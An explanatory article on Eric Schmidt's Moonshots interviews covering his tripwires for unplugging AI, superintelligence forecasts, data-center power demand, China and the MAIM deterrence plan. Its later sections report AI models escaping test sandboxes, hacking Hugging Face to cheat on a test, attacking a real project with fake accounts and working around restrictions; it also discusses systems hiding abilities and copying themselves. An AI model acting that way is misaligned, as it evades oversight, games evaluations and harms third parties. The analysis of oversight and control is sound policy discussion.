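# Eric Schmidt's interviews about AI on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis

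## The first interviews, 2022 to 2024, and when to unplug an AI system

Eric Schmidt is an American software engineer and investor who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He stayed on as executive chairman, first of Google and then of its parent company Alphabet, and advised on technology until 2020. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, according to the notes to Moonshots' *How Governments Should Handle AI Policy & Deepfakes w/ Eric Schmidt* (2024). He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). He wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. The computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher co-wrote *The Age of AI* with them, and the former Microsoft executive Craig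 Mundie co-wrote *Genesis*. Kissinger died in 2023, about a year before *Genesis* came out, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025).

Peter Diamandis hosts the podcast *Moonshots* and founded XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize contests for technical feats. He believes technology will make most of what people need cheap or free, which he calls abundance. In episode 206 of *Moonshots* (2025), he predicted that AI would provide the best health care for free, much as Google had provided information. Schmidt had warned a moment earlier that the gains might go mainly to a few countries and firms. Schmidt is still an ally, and in March 2026 he told Diamandis's summit audience that the abundance movement "is correct" (The Singju Post, *Moonshots 241 w Eric Schmidt*, 2026).

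The two men have had five main conversations on the show, and Schmidt had a sixth with Diamandis's co-host, the investor Dave Blundin.

| Episode | Date | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2022 (recorded in April) | Diamandis's Abundance360 summit |
| 99 | 2 May 2024 | Abundance360 summit |
| 183 | July 2025 (recorded 5 June) | Studio in Santa Monica, with Blundin |
| 206 | November 2025 | Live at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Saudi Arabia, with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li |
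| 207 | November 2025 | Schmidt and Blundin on the US and China |
| 241 | 24 March 2026 | Abundance summit, with Blundin |

Diamandis recorded episodes 7, 99 and 241 in front of people who had come to his own event, most of whom presumably already liked the thesis. He and Schmidt are also friends. Diamandis says that at their first lunch, Schmidt agreed to join a $2.5 million donor circle before the conversation had properly started. Schmidt also has money in AI, including in a data center company he started with friends. None of this makes his claims wrong, but the hosts seldom press him with follow-up questions.

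A few terms recur in the interviews. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, in Schmidt's usage, is AI whose intelligence exceeds the sum of what all humans can do. Li, sitting next to him in Saudi Arabia, used the more common and less demanding definition, AI that is better than any human, and pointed out that AI already meets it in some areas, since practically nobody can translate among dozens of languages. The San Francisco consensus is Schmidt's name for the belief, common among AI developers there, that superintelligence is a few years away. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. A tripwire is an observable behaviour that, in Schmidt's view, should make people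 step in or switch a system off.

Little of this came up in the 2022 conversation. Schmidt told stories about slipping past security at a Soyuz rocket launch and vomiting on a zero-gravity flight in front of Google customers. He and Diamandis also discussed ocean clean-up and Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, which looks for unusually talented people and backs them to work on hard problems. He did express regret about social media. According to a summary of Moonshots' *Ex-Google CEO on the Consequences of an A.I*, he admitted that he had paid little attention to it fifteen years earlier, and that feeds which use AI to provoke outrage had never been part of the plan. He made a similar complaint in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, saying that goals for revenue and engagement can conflict with democratic values. The problem there was that people had chosen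 bad objectives. By 2024 he was worried about systems that people might not be able to understand at all.

### The danger points of 2024

Schmidt's second appearance lasted a little over half an hour. He expected AI to move from language to action, with systems writing and running programs to do what users ask. That raises the stakes of a mistake, because a bad program can act on it. According to a summary of Moonshots' *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes*, he named three danger points: recursive self-improvement, agents that invent their own languages, and AI doing advanced mathematics on its own. A group of about twenty scientists around him thought the situation was fine for now but worried about the future.

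Self-improvement makes an AI system harder to check, because a test result holds only for the version tested, and a system that keeps learning by itself will be somewhat different a week later. Schmidt described the difficulty the same year in an interview with Noema, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. Testers can put all their old questions to a new model, but if it has discovered something nobody has thought of, they won't know to ask about it. In a talk at Harvard he illustrated the problem with a story. Someone tells a computer to learn everything. It learns French and politics, and eventually it learns about electricity, works out that it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. The story is cartoonish, but it shows how an instruction that mentions nothing harmful could still lead to harm.

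The second danger point, which Schmidt called "the limit" when speaking to Noema, comes when people can no longer read the messages that agents send each other. Agents that work together communicate mostly in English, so an engineer can open the log and see what they are doing. In a TED interview in April 2025, transcribed as Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt asked the audience to imagine that each of them was an agent, and that one of them decided a new computer language would be more efficient than a human one. "The correct answer is unplug you," he said, because people watching could no longer tell whether the agents were doing something terrible or something wonderful.

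This is the strictest of his criteria because it requires no sign of harm. Agents could meet it just by finding a more efficient way to communicate. It would also miss an agent that misleads people in plain English. Computers already exchange a lot of data that no person can read at sight, so a usable version of the rule would have to depend on whether anyone can translate the messages back, which Schmidt hasn't spelled out.

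It is less obvious why mathematics is on the list, and his later remarks offer the best explanation. In episode 183 of Moonshots (2025) he argued that mathematics and programming use small vocabularies compared with human language, and that a system can practise them endlessly, needing more electricity but no sensors or real-world data. In Saudi Arabia he put cyberattacks in the same group. If he is right, a system that does original mathematics unaided can probably also write and break software without being slowed by laboratory work or human colleagues. If proofs also arrive faster than specialists can read them, people have to rely on another machine to check them.

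### How the list changed

Schmidt returned to the subject on ABC News in December 2024. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) quotes him as saying, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." He added that somebody had better have a "hand on the plug, metaphorically". Quartz quoted him from the same interview as expecting computers that run "on their own, deciding what they want to do". Six months later, in the Santa Monica studio, he used the word "tripwires" and gave a list that kept little of the 2024 version.

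| Occasion | What should make people step in |
|---|---|
| Moonshots, 2024 summit | Recursive self-improvement; agents' own languages; advanced autonomous mathematics |
| Noema, 2024 | Agents that communicate and act in ways people do not understand |
| ABC News, December 2024, in Confino | A system that can improve itself |
| TED, April 2025, in Coconote | Agents' own language; self-improvement that people cannot control; direct access to weapons; a system that copies itself without permission |
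| Moonshots, recorded June 2025 | A system that generates its own objectives; one that escapes its operators' control; one that lies to get access to weapons |

Schmidt dropped mathematics from his warnings completely. By the summer of 2025 he expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year and counted them among the benefits of AI, though it is hard to see what had made them safer.

In December Schmidt said people should think hard about unplugging a system that can improve itself. By June he was telling Diamandis and Blundin, "We've already crossed that," in the sense that systems were learning as they ran, within limited functions. He moved the threshold to systems that can generate their own objective and their own question, which they still could not do. (He has changed the definition since, and in March 2026 he said that recursive self-improvement was not happening yet.) The stricter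 version is defensible because it describes what people actually fear, which is not a system that gets a bit better at a narrow task. But a threshold gives very little protection if the person who set it can redefine it after a system crosses it.

Some of the criteria are also easier to observe than others. A model that copies itself to an outside server has to send files across a network, where monitors can look for them. Only someone who already knows the truth can recognize a lie. A new objective may be the hardest to detect, because any capable agent sets itself smaller goals while pursuing the one it received, and people would have to decide when a smaller goal has become an end in itself rather than a means to the user's goal.

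Schmidt's remedy had weakened by the July episode. At TED, his answer to an unreadable language was to unplug the system. In July he said "we're watching" the tripwires and predicted that somebody would eventually pay attention to them, but he never said what should happen when one of them trips.

### Whose hand is on the plug?

Someone has to decide whether to unplug a system that crosses one of Schmidt's tripwires. He told ABC that government has a role, and relayed Kissinger's view that technologists should not make these decisions alone. In Noema he described a system in which government institutes would measure the most advanced models and private firms would verify what companies said about them. AI would also check AI, because the work was too much for people alone. But in the July 2025 episode he said that the new US administration had replaced the Biden-era safety institutes with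 a safety assessment program, and that the government was not focused on his tripwires. If the government doesn't make the decision, it falls to the developer, which has the most to lose from unplugging the system.

Schmidt was more optimistic about whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, as a professor might supervise a smarter student. Researchers were studying the question, and he said, "It appears that we can," but gave no results.

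Schmidt gave the most sweeping version of his remedy at Harvard, where he said that once the computers start talking to each other in a language people can't understand, we unplug them all. Readers who argued about the talk online questioned who "we" would be. One listed what the plan assumes. Some group of people must have physical access to every machine involved and be able to talk to each other over a network the AI cannot touch. They must agree quickly, knowing that the order to shut down might be fake, and be willing to act even if hospitals, transport and banks now run on those systems. They need honest information about how capable the systems are, although a system smart enough to improve itself may be smart enough to hide its abilities. Every company and government must also open its systems to them. Another reader rewrote Schmidt's passage as if it were about a fire, saying that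 a few hours after the first flames the fires will start to join up, and that we will then simply unkindle them.

The joke is about timing, and I think any defence of Schmidt has to begin there, since the ABC version at least includes having someone ready beforehand. The need for everyone to agree is a problem for shutting down all systems at once, but hardly affects a company that wants to stop one model on its own servers. Damage to hospitals is a serious objection after deployment and a minor one during testing. Unplugging therefore works best early, on a single system, where it was built. That claim is narrower and much better than the one he made at Harvard.

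Unplugging an AI system does not stop copies of it running elsewhere. Blundin raised this in Santa Monica, drawing a contrast with films in which a SWAT team ends the problem by blowing up the data center. Only training needs a huge data center. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can run on four or eight graphics chips in a box that fits on a table. Schmidt agreed that people could steal the weights, and he was not convinced that the most powerful models would stay in the ten or so places that might build them. An open-weight model has no central plug, because anyone can download its weights and run it. This makes escape an odd signal for unplugging a system, since people would have to catch the attempt before it succeeded. After that, switching off the original would leave the copy running.

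At TED, the interviewer asked Schmidt about Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who wanted laboratories to halt work on autonomous agents. Schmidt called the concerns legitimate but preferred guardrails to a halt, because "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work". A few minutes later he said that being six months behind in a race to superintelligence could be fatal, because the leader's rate of improvement keeps rising and the follower never catches up.

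Together, those two answers weaken the unplugging proposal somewhat. Schmidt would have a company think about stopping when its AI begins to improve itself, but by his own account of the race, that is also when the company has the most to lose by stopping. It would need some assurance that the others would stop too. Schmidt did offer reasons for hope. He told Noema that well-run Western companies fear lawsuits, and he said at Harvard that most people in the industry expect a serious regulatory response once self-improvement begins. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a regulator in one country cannot switch off a computer in another.

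### One system or a whole field

In March 2026 Schmidt told the summit audience that AI was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". At the end of the session he said he wasn't suggesting slowing anything down. These remarks don't strictly reverse his "hand on the plug" position, because a laboratory can stop one model while AI research carries on. At TED, he had also opposed halting the field in the same answer in which he listed the reasons for unplugging a system.

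The 2026 statement changes how much unplugging a system can achieve. If development continues everywhere else, another developer may reach the same point some months after one dangerous system is stopped. The rule can protect people for long only if every developer at the frontier follows it. Schmidt's earlier worry about agents talking among themselves had also faded by then. He still expected unpredictable effects when people combine agents from incompatible vendors, but he now listed this among the "problems to be solved", alongside jobs and the safety of teenagers, and did not mention unplugging systems.

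### What had tripped by December 2026

AI has passed the mathematics point. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and the laboratories kept releasing stronger models.

Of Schmidt's conditions for unplugging an AI system, escape is the one that has most clearly come close to being met. In June 2025 he said that no system had yet tried to get away from its operators' control. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of their containment during internal testing in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They stole no customer data. This falls short of the escape Schmidt described, in which a system copies itself to a safe place and stays there. The models also had not invented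 their own objective. They were trying to get a good score on a test that people had set them, using a method nobody had approved.

Two reports from October 2026 bear on deception. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, described an Anthropic model that attacked a real software project during a test and used fake accounts in the process. Anthropic, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Neither case involved lying to obtain a weapon. But Schmidt's wording assumes that a system would have to deceive someone to get a weapon, and a model that is good at hacking can already use that skill as one.

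Developers did switch things off, on a small scale. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and disclosed the incident the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. This is the narrow version of Schmidt's proposal, and it worked in that a company noticed a problem and stopped a system. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to the company's own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered in August.

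## July 2025: superintelligence within ten years, with electricity as the limit

How soon Schmidt's tripwires matter depends on how fast AI improves, and in episode 183 he forecast dates for that progress. He made the forecasts on 5 June 2025, six weeks before Moonshots published them, so the deadlines below are counted from June.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| World-class AI mathematicians | One year | June 2026 |
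| World-class AI programmers | One or two years | June 2026 to June 2027 |
| Specialized "savants" in every field | Five years | June 2030 |
| Superintelligence | Ten years | June 2035 |

He wasn't equally sure of all four. He called the savants "pretty much in the bag", but in April he had told Congress only that the industry believed superintelligence could come within a decade. According to the official record of that hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he expected AI to match top graduate students in mathematics within a year. But by June he expected it to be world-class.

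Blundin, not Schmidt, predicted that AI would build its own scaffolding in 2025, relaying a conversation he'd had at OpenAI. Scaffolding is the framework of steps that people lay out to get a model through a long task. The episode's opening clips play this prediction right after Schmidt's ten-year answer.

### San Francisco's dates, stretched

Diamandis suggested a much earlier date. He said Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected an intelligence explosion around 2026 or 2027. Schmidt called this the San Francisco consensus and said its dates were "probably off by one and a half or two times". By that estimate, something predicted to happen in two years would take three or four.

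In March 2026 he told the summit audience that people in San Francisco expected superintelligence within two to three years, according to The Singju Post. This was their forecast rather than Schmidt's own. The same correction extends it to three to six years, or 2029 to 2032, which is well within his own ten-year forecast.

Schmidt didn't explain the multiplier. He came closest later in the July episode, in a discussion of jobs, when he pointed out that more than 20 years separated the first big contest for driverless cars, in 2004, from taxis that people can take every day. That example involves regulated machines on public roads, so it is weaker evidence about software that needs only electricity. He largely accepted the San Francisco view for mathematics and programming.

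### Mathematicians and programmers

Schmidt puts those two fields first partly because they have small vocabularies and allow endless practice. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), his statement to the House committee, adds that the system's answers can be checked, which he didn't mention on the show. The system attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempt, and the successes become training material for the next round. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so the system can repeat this cycle as often as the electricity supply allows. Schmidt calls such fields "scale-free". Biology isn't one of them, because somebody has to run the experiment and wait for the result.

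Programming fits the description less well than mathematics does, because a proof checker checks the whole proof, while tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Schmidt's best story about programming, from March 2026, depends on a good test. A programmer at a startup Schmidt is involved with specifies the user interface he wants, writes a function to evaluate the result, and starts the system at seven in the evening. It finishes at about four in the morning, while he sleeps, and he looks at the result after breakfast. Schmidt estimated that the same work at Google would have taken him ten programmers and six months.

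That is roughly 10,000 hours of labour, far more than researchers have measured in any single task. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the longest tasks, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. A night's work may combine many smaller tasks. But Schmidt didn't say how many nights produce something useless, so his story is better evidence of how programmers now work than of how much they get done.

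His forecast for programmers runs to June 2027 and is already partly right. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization. They do less well when judged by someone who will have to maintain the code. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%.

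The mathematics forecast came true on time or a few months late, depending on what counts as world-class. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. Schmidt deserves credit for his date, which looked aggressive when he gave it.

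The deadlines for Schmidt's predictions about AI savants and superintelligence haven't passed yet. The superintelligence prediction may be hard to judge even in 2035, because nobody knows how to measure the sum of what all humans can do.

### The jump between fields

Schmidt's doubt about the later forecasts was whether AI could transfer ideas between fields as great scientists do, which neither proofs nor software tests can settle. Such scientists, he observed, often recognize a pattern from one field in an unrelated one and apply the same tools there. The models of 2025 could not do that, and he said "We won't know for years" whether they could learn to. He attributed this to training, which rewards a model for reaching a fixed goal, such as answering a question or beating a human, while in original research the rules keep changing. He called this the non-stationarity problem.

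It is the main obstacle between Schmidt's five-year forecast of savants and his ten-year forecast of superintelligence. Savants that stay inside their own fields would be very useful, but they wouldn't add up to superintelligence, and Schmidt asked whether they would ever "unify". The proofs of 2026 don't settle the question, since people posed the problems and the systems had a defined goal. Neither does the example of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Schmidt and Blundin both admired in March 2026. The team that beat the best human players at the board game Go went on to predict how proteins fold, but people made the leap from one field to the other.

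According to Coconote, Schmidt told his TED audience that if researchers solve the problem, "we're going to need even more data centers." Those centers need electricity, which is the limit he worries about most.

### Where the 92 gigawatts came from

Schmidt said in the July episode that AI "accelerates to its natural limit", and that the limit is electricity. A model that plans has to try an approach, check it, back up and try another. At TED he cited estimates that this multiplies the computation by at least 100 and perhaps by 1,000. He told Diamandis and Blundin, as he had testified, that the United States was expected to need another 92 gigawatts of power. Smith (2025) quotes the same figure in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*.

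Schmidt gave a different figure in his opening statement to Congress. He told the committee that one of the estimates he found most likely was an additional 29 GW for data centers by 2027 and 67 GW more by 2030, a total of 96 GW. His written testimony has no national total. At TED the same week, he attributed a figure of 90 GW to "one calculation". He did not say on any of these occasions who had done the calculation or what it assumed. The nearest match among the documents the committee put on record is in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS. According to the report, which drew on data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip orders and construction sites, over 80 GW of data center capacity could come online by 2030. It is only a guess that Schmidt had this report in mind.

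Schmidt has used the 92 GW figure to mean two different things. In 2025 it was how much more power the country would need. In March 2026 he called it a "92 GW shortage of power in America between now and 2030". A shortage is what remains after subtracting what power companies are going to build, so the two figures can be equal only if they build nothing.

According to the official record, Schmidt also said that many people expect the industry's share of electricity generation to rise from 3 percent to 99 percent. The 99 must be a slip or a transcription error. In March 2026 he said 10 percent, which is close to what researchers expect.

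Over the same period, his count of equivalent nuclear plants fell from 92 to about 60, but only because he assumed larger plants. He allowed 1 GW per plant in 2025 and 1.5 GW in 2026, which gives 61. Both sizes are reasonable, since a typical American reactor produces about 1 GW and many plants have more than one reactor.

Schmidt joked in July that he was glad the technology companies signing nuclear contracts expected to be around for the 20 years it would take to build the plants. The small modular reactor he mentioned, at 300 megawatts and due in 2030, would supply about 0.3% of the 92 GW. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes loans to restart two closed plants and a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Reactors still under construction in 2030 won't supply electricity that year. Schmidt told Congress that the practical path was natural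 gas plus renewables.

### What it would cost

In March 2026 Schmidt put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion in hardware, software and data centers. He didn't list power stations. At that rate, a hundred gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, or $1 trillion a year for five years. He thought American investors could raise the money.

Earning the money back is harder. In the July episode he called the economics "unproven" and worked through the cost of one site. Writing off $50 billion costs $12.5 billion a year over four years, or $16.7 billion a year over three, which he rounded to "10 or 15". For 100 GW, the annual cost would be $1.25 to $1.67 trillion, excluding staff and electricity.

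Electricity is a small part of the total cost. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW data center running at full capacity all year would spend about $700 million on power, roughly a twentieth of the write-off. Its owner could pay double without much difficulty. So the limit Schmidt describes has more to do with how long it takes to get electricity than with what it costs.

London Economics (2025) disputes even that. The consultancy compared American forecasts of data center demand with the global supply of chips and concluded that there won't be enough chips to meet the forecasts. If that is right, some of the power stations would have no data centers to supply. In July 2025 Schmidt said the limit was electricity, not chips, but by March 2026 he was saying that everybody was out of both.

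Schmidt has a stock answer to people who say better chips and algorithms will reduce the need for power: "Grove giveth, Gates taketh away." Andy Grove's Intel made computers faster, and Bill Gates's Microsoft wrote software that used up the gain. Diamandis said this is what economists call the Jevons paradox. If engineers halve the energy each answer takes, total energy use still rises if people ask for more than twice as many answers.

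Blundin gave an example that supports Schmidt's rule. His companies use AI for customer service and sales calls, each worth $10 to $1,000, and the computing costs 10 or 20 cents per call. A business in that position would happily buy much more computing to make the calls slightly better. But efficiency can sometimes reduce demand. Schmidt noted that American electricity demand had declined for a while because of conservation, even though people were buying a great many computers. His rule applies when buyers want far more computing than they can get, and it would stop holding if they had enough.

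### Demand and supply in 2026

Forecasters disagree about how much power data centers use now, as well as how much they will use in 2030. Utility Dive reported an estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF, and S&P Global reported one from its 451 Research group. Goldman Sachs (2026) and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) give other estimates.

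| Estimate | 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | Over 47 GW installed | 118 GW in 2030 |
| 451 Research | 64.4 GW | 183.2 GW in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | 31 GW | 66 GW in 2027 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | – | 11.8% of US electricity in 2030 (range 9.5% to 15.3%) |

Schmidt's 92 GW is additional power, so it should be compared with the growth in other forecasts. BloombergNEF's figures imply growth of about 71 GW, and 451 Research's imply about 119 GW. The Berkeley estimate is much lower. If Americans use around 4,700 terawatt-hours in 2030, somewhat more than today, then 11.8% is an average draw of about 63 GW for all data centers, old and new. Even the top of the range is only 82 GW. Capacity has to exceed average use, but that explains only part of the difference.

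A lot of this is due to differences in method. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) warns that counting requests to connect to the grid leads to an overestimate, because a developer can file several requests for one project. The Berkeley researchers counted equipment shipments instead. According to Utility Dive, utilities' forecasts added up to 90 GW of new data center load by 2030, very close to Schmidt's number, but the consultancy Grid Strategies thought 65 GW more likely. In July 2025 the Energy Department attributed only 50 GW of new peak demand to data centers.

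Schmidt's 92 GW was a high estimate when he gave it, but it looks less extreme now because forecasters keep raising their estimates. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52% in a few months. The Electric Power Research Institute's latest projections are about 60% higher than those of two years earlier, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

Construction is behind the forecasts. Adding 92 GW evenly from 2026 to 2030 would require more than 18 GW a year. Developers added 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected another 11.5 GW by December, according to the American Public Power Association. The bank expected only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to arrive on time.

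S&P Global found that the country has about 70 GW of spare generating capacity even in the tightest hours, while new data centers have requested about 85 GW by 2030. The gap is 15 GW, far less than 92 GW. The analysts warned that data centers face much tighter constraints than this subtraction suggests, and spare capacity in one state is of little use to a data center in another.

Flexible data centers could narrow the gap. Power companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that uses less power at peak times, or runs on its own batteries, could connect without requiring a new power station. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, told the 2025 hearing that flexible loads and better use of existing lines were "absolutely indispensable". By Schmidt's cost figures, switching off for 100 hours a year would waste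 about 1 percent of the annual write-off, far less than the cost of waiting a year for a connection. Switching off suits some work better than others. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the same hearing that training large models takes a continuous source of power.

Schmidt prefers that data centers have their own power supply. In April 2025 he told the committee that a power plant beside each data center would be ideal but that 5 GW sites were too big for this. By March 2026 he was describing a standard site as about 400 MW, and in *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026), an article for Fortune, he urged companies to build their own supply. They would keep the grid as a backup and eventually sell it their surplus, so that households don't pay for AI through their electricity bills. Schmidt has a business interest in how data centers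 are powered, as co-founder and chairman of the data center company Bolt.

He also supports putting data centers in space, and cheerfully gave his part-ownership of a rocket company as the reason. Power there would be practically unlimited, but there is no air to carry heat away from the chips, and radiation can damage them. He thinks the technology is understood and that choosing between orbit and the ground is a business question.

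## 2025 to 2026: China, deterrence and the spread of powerful models

In episode 183 of Moonshots, Schmidt said that China, unlike America, had plenty of electricity, and that if it also got the chips, "it's going to be one heck of a race." A year earlier he had put China two years behind. "I was clearly wrong," he now said, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. By his account, its latest model had slightly outscored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after Gemini topped the leaderboards. The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

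In July Schmidt thought American limits on chip exports had slowed China but not stopped it. Banned chips were still getting in, DeepSeek also used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and some newer training methods seemed to work on weaker hardware. By November he was giving the limits much more weight. According to a machine-generated summary of his talk with Blundin, Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 207*, he expected the United States to win the race to AGI because of its controls on hardware exports, and China to dominate robotics and clean-energy equipment. In episode 206 of Moonshots, released the same week, he attributed the American lead to deep capital markets and chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and said China had neither. The supply of those chips depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims.

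Schmidt's views are easier to reconcile if there are two races, one to build the most advanced AI and one to put AI into wide use. In March 2026 he told the summit audience that American companies were concentrating on AGI and superintelligence, while Chinese companies relied less on central computing and more on surrounding their customers with AI. Chip controls matter most in the first race. A country could be months behind on the best model and still lead in the number of factories and gadgets that use a good one.

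Schmidt stressed in the same session that China was a competitor and not an enemy, and Diamandis thanked him for it. But in written testimony to Congress, Schmidt (2025) said of AI and energy, "We are in a race, and we must win," and in March he still wanted America to do whatever it took to win.

### Motors, batteries and cheap robots

Schmidt's case for China in robotics starts with electric vehicles. He called it an error to have let China dominate them, and said Americans don't notice because their country keeps Chinese cars out. He described a robot as a brain plus actuators, the motors that move its joints. Electric-vehicle suppliers already make the same kinds of motors and systems, in huge factories and under what he called brutal competition. Blundin, who had been touring makers of humanoid robots, added that American firms such as Figure build nearly everything themselves because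 they have no suppliers to buy from.

Schmidt limited the claim to cheap robots, excluding industrial and expensive ones, according to The Singju Post. He called today's cheap robots "fun toys". In Saudi Arabia, Li had warned that human-level dexterity was still a long way off. So China's lead in hardware may not matter much yet, but whoever solves the software will want millions of cheap robots to run it, and China is better placed to build them.

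According to the November summary, Schmidt said China added 172 GW of solar panels in one year, while America needs 92 GW of extra power. The comparison overstates China's advantage, because panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud. Over a year, 172 GW of panels might supply as much electricity as 25 or 30 large reactors, which is still far more than the United States is building.

### How mutual assured AI malfunction works

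To keep the race from becoming a war, Schmidt proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. He published the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper written with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the cold war standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

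On the show, Schmidt played China and Diamandis played the United States. In his scenario, the Americans are ahead and eventually do something that China sees as a real threat to its sovereignty, which tempts China to slow them down with a cyberattack. His remedy is to make sure the Americans can do the same to China, so that each side avoids provoking the other. Both need to know where the chips and the big training runs are. Schmidt wants the US government to require location tracking for chips, and he thinks it would be easy because a chip is a computer and can report its own location, with some cryptography to verify the report.

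The paper's version is more aggressive than Schmidt's, which sounds like two states deterring each other with their arsenals. The paper describes a standing threat of preventive attack, in which a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the project before it succeeds, even if the rival hasn't attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation.

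The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down. A state might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Meanwhile, the two governments would discuss which projects they won't tolerate, build data centers far from cities so that a strike kills fewer people, and avoid fortifying them heavily. The clearest example of an intolerable project is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

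Schmidt acknowledged that the plan rests on debatable assumptions, including that everyone reaches superintelligence at roughly the same time. That assumption is odd, because if both sides arrive together, neither is about to dominate the other, and most of the reason for sabotage disappears. The plan makes more sense if, as he said at TED, a six-month lead could be decisive. It also requires governments to be able to stop or at least delay a particular project, which is hard to reconcile with his later remark that no government can stop or control AI.

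### The critics and the replies

Progress in AI is harder to recognize than a missile launch, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would rather see states deter advanced AI development altogether, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that fully automated research is about the last point at which a rival could still react. It also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to tell whether the other side has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage.

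Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while a recursion would take place on a company's own computers, and its staff might disagree about whether it had begun.

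*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes two ways to misread a rival. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack, or it might miss a new model design and lose the race. The commentary's best example is DeepSeek, the company that changed Schmidt's mind. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in two American administrations in January 2025, partly because its makers had gained so much from better algorithms, which can't be detected by counting chips or buildings.

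The reply is that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The first point is fair, because states will spy on each other and worry about surprises whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But a policy of striking early makes a wrong guess more harmful.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a rival's project, because developers who discover a spoiled training run can go back to the last good copy. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges and probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival,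 because it could make the rival spend money on defences and steer it away from the riskiest methods. That is a reasonable case for delay, but it falls well short of "assured" malfunction.

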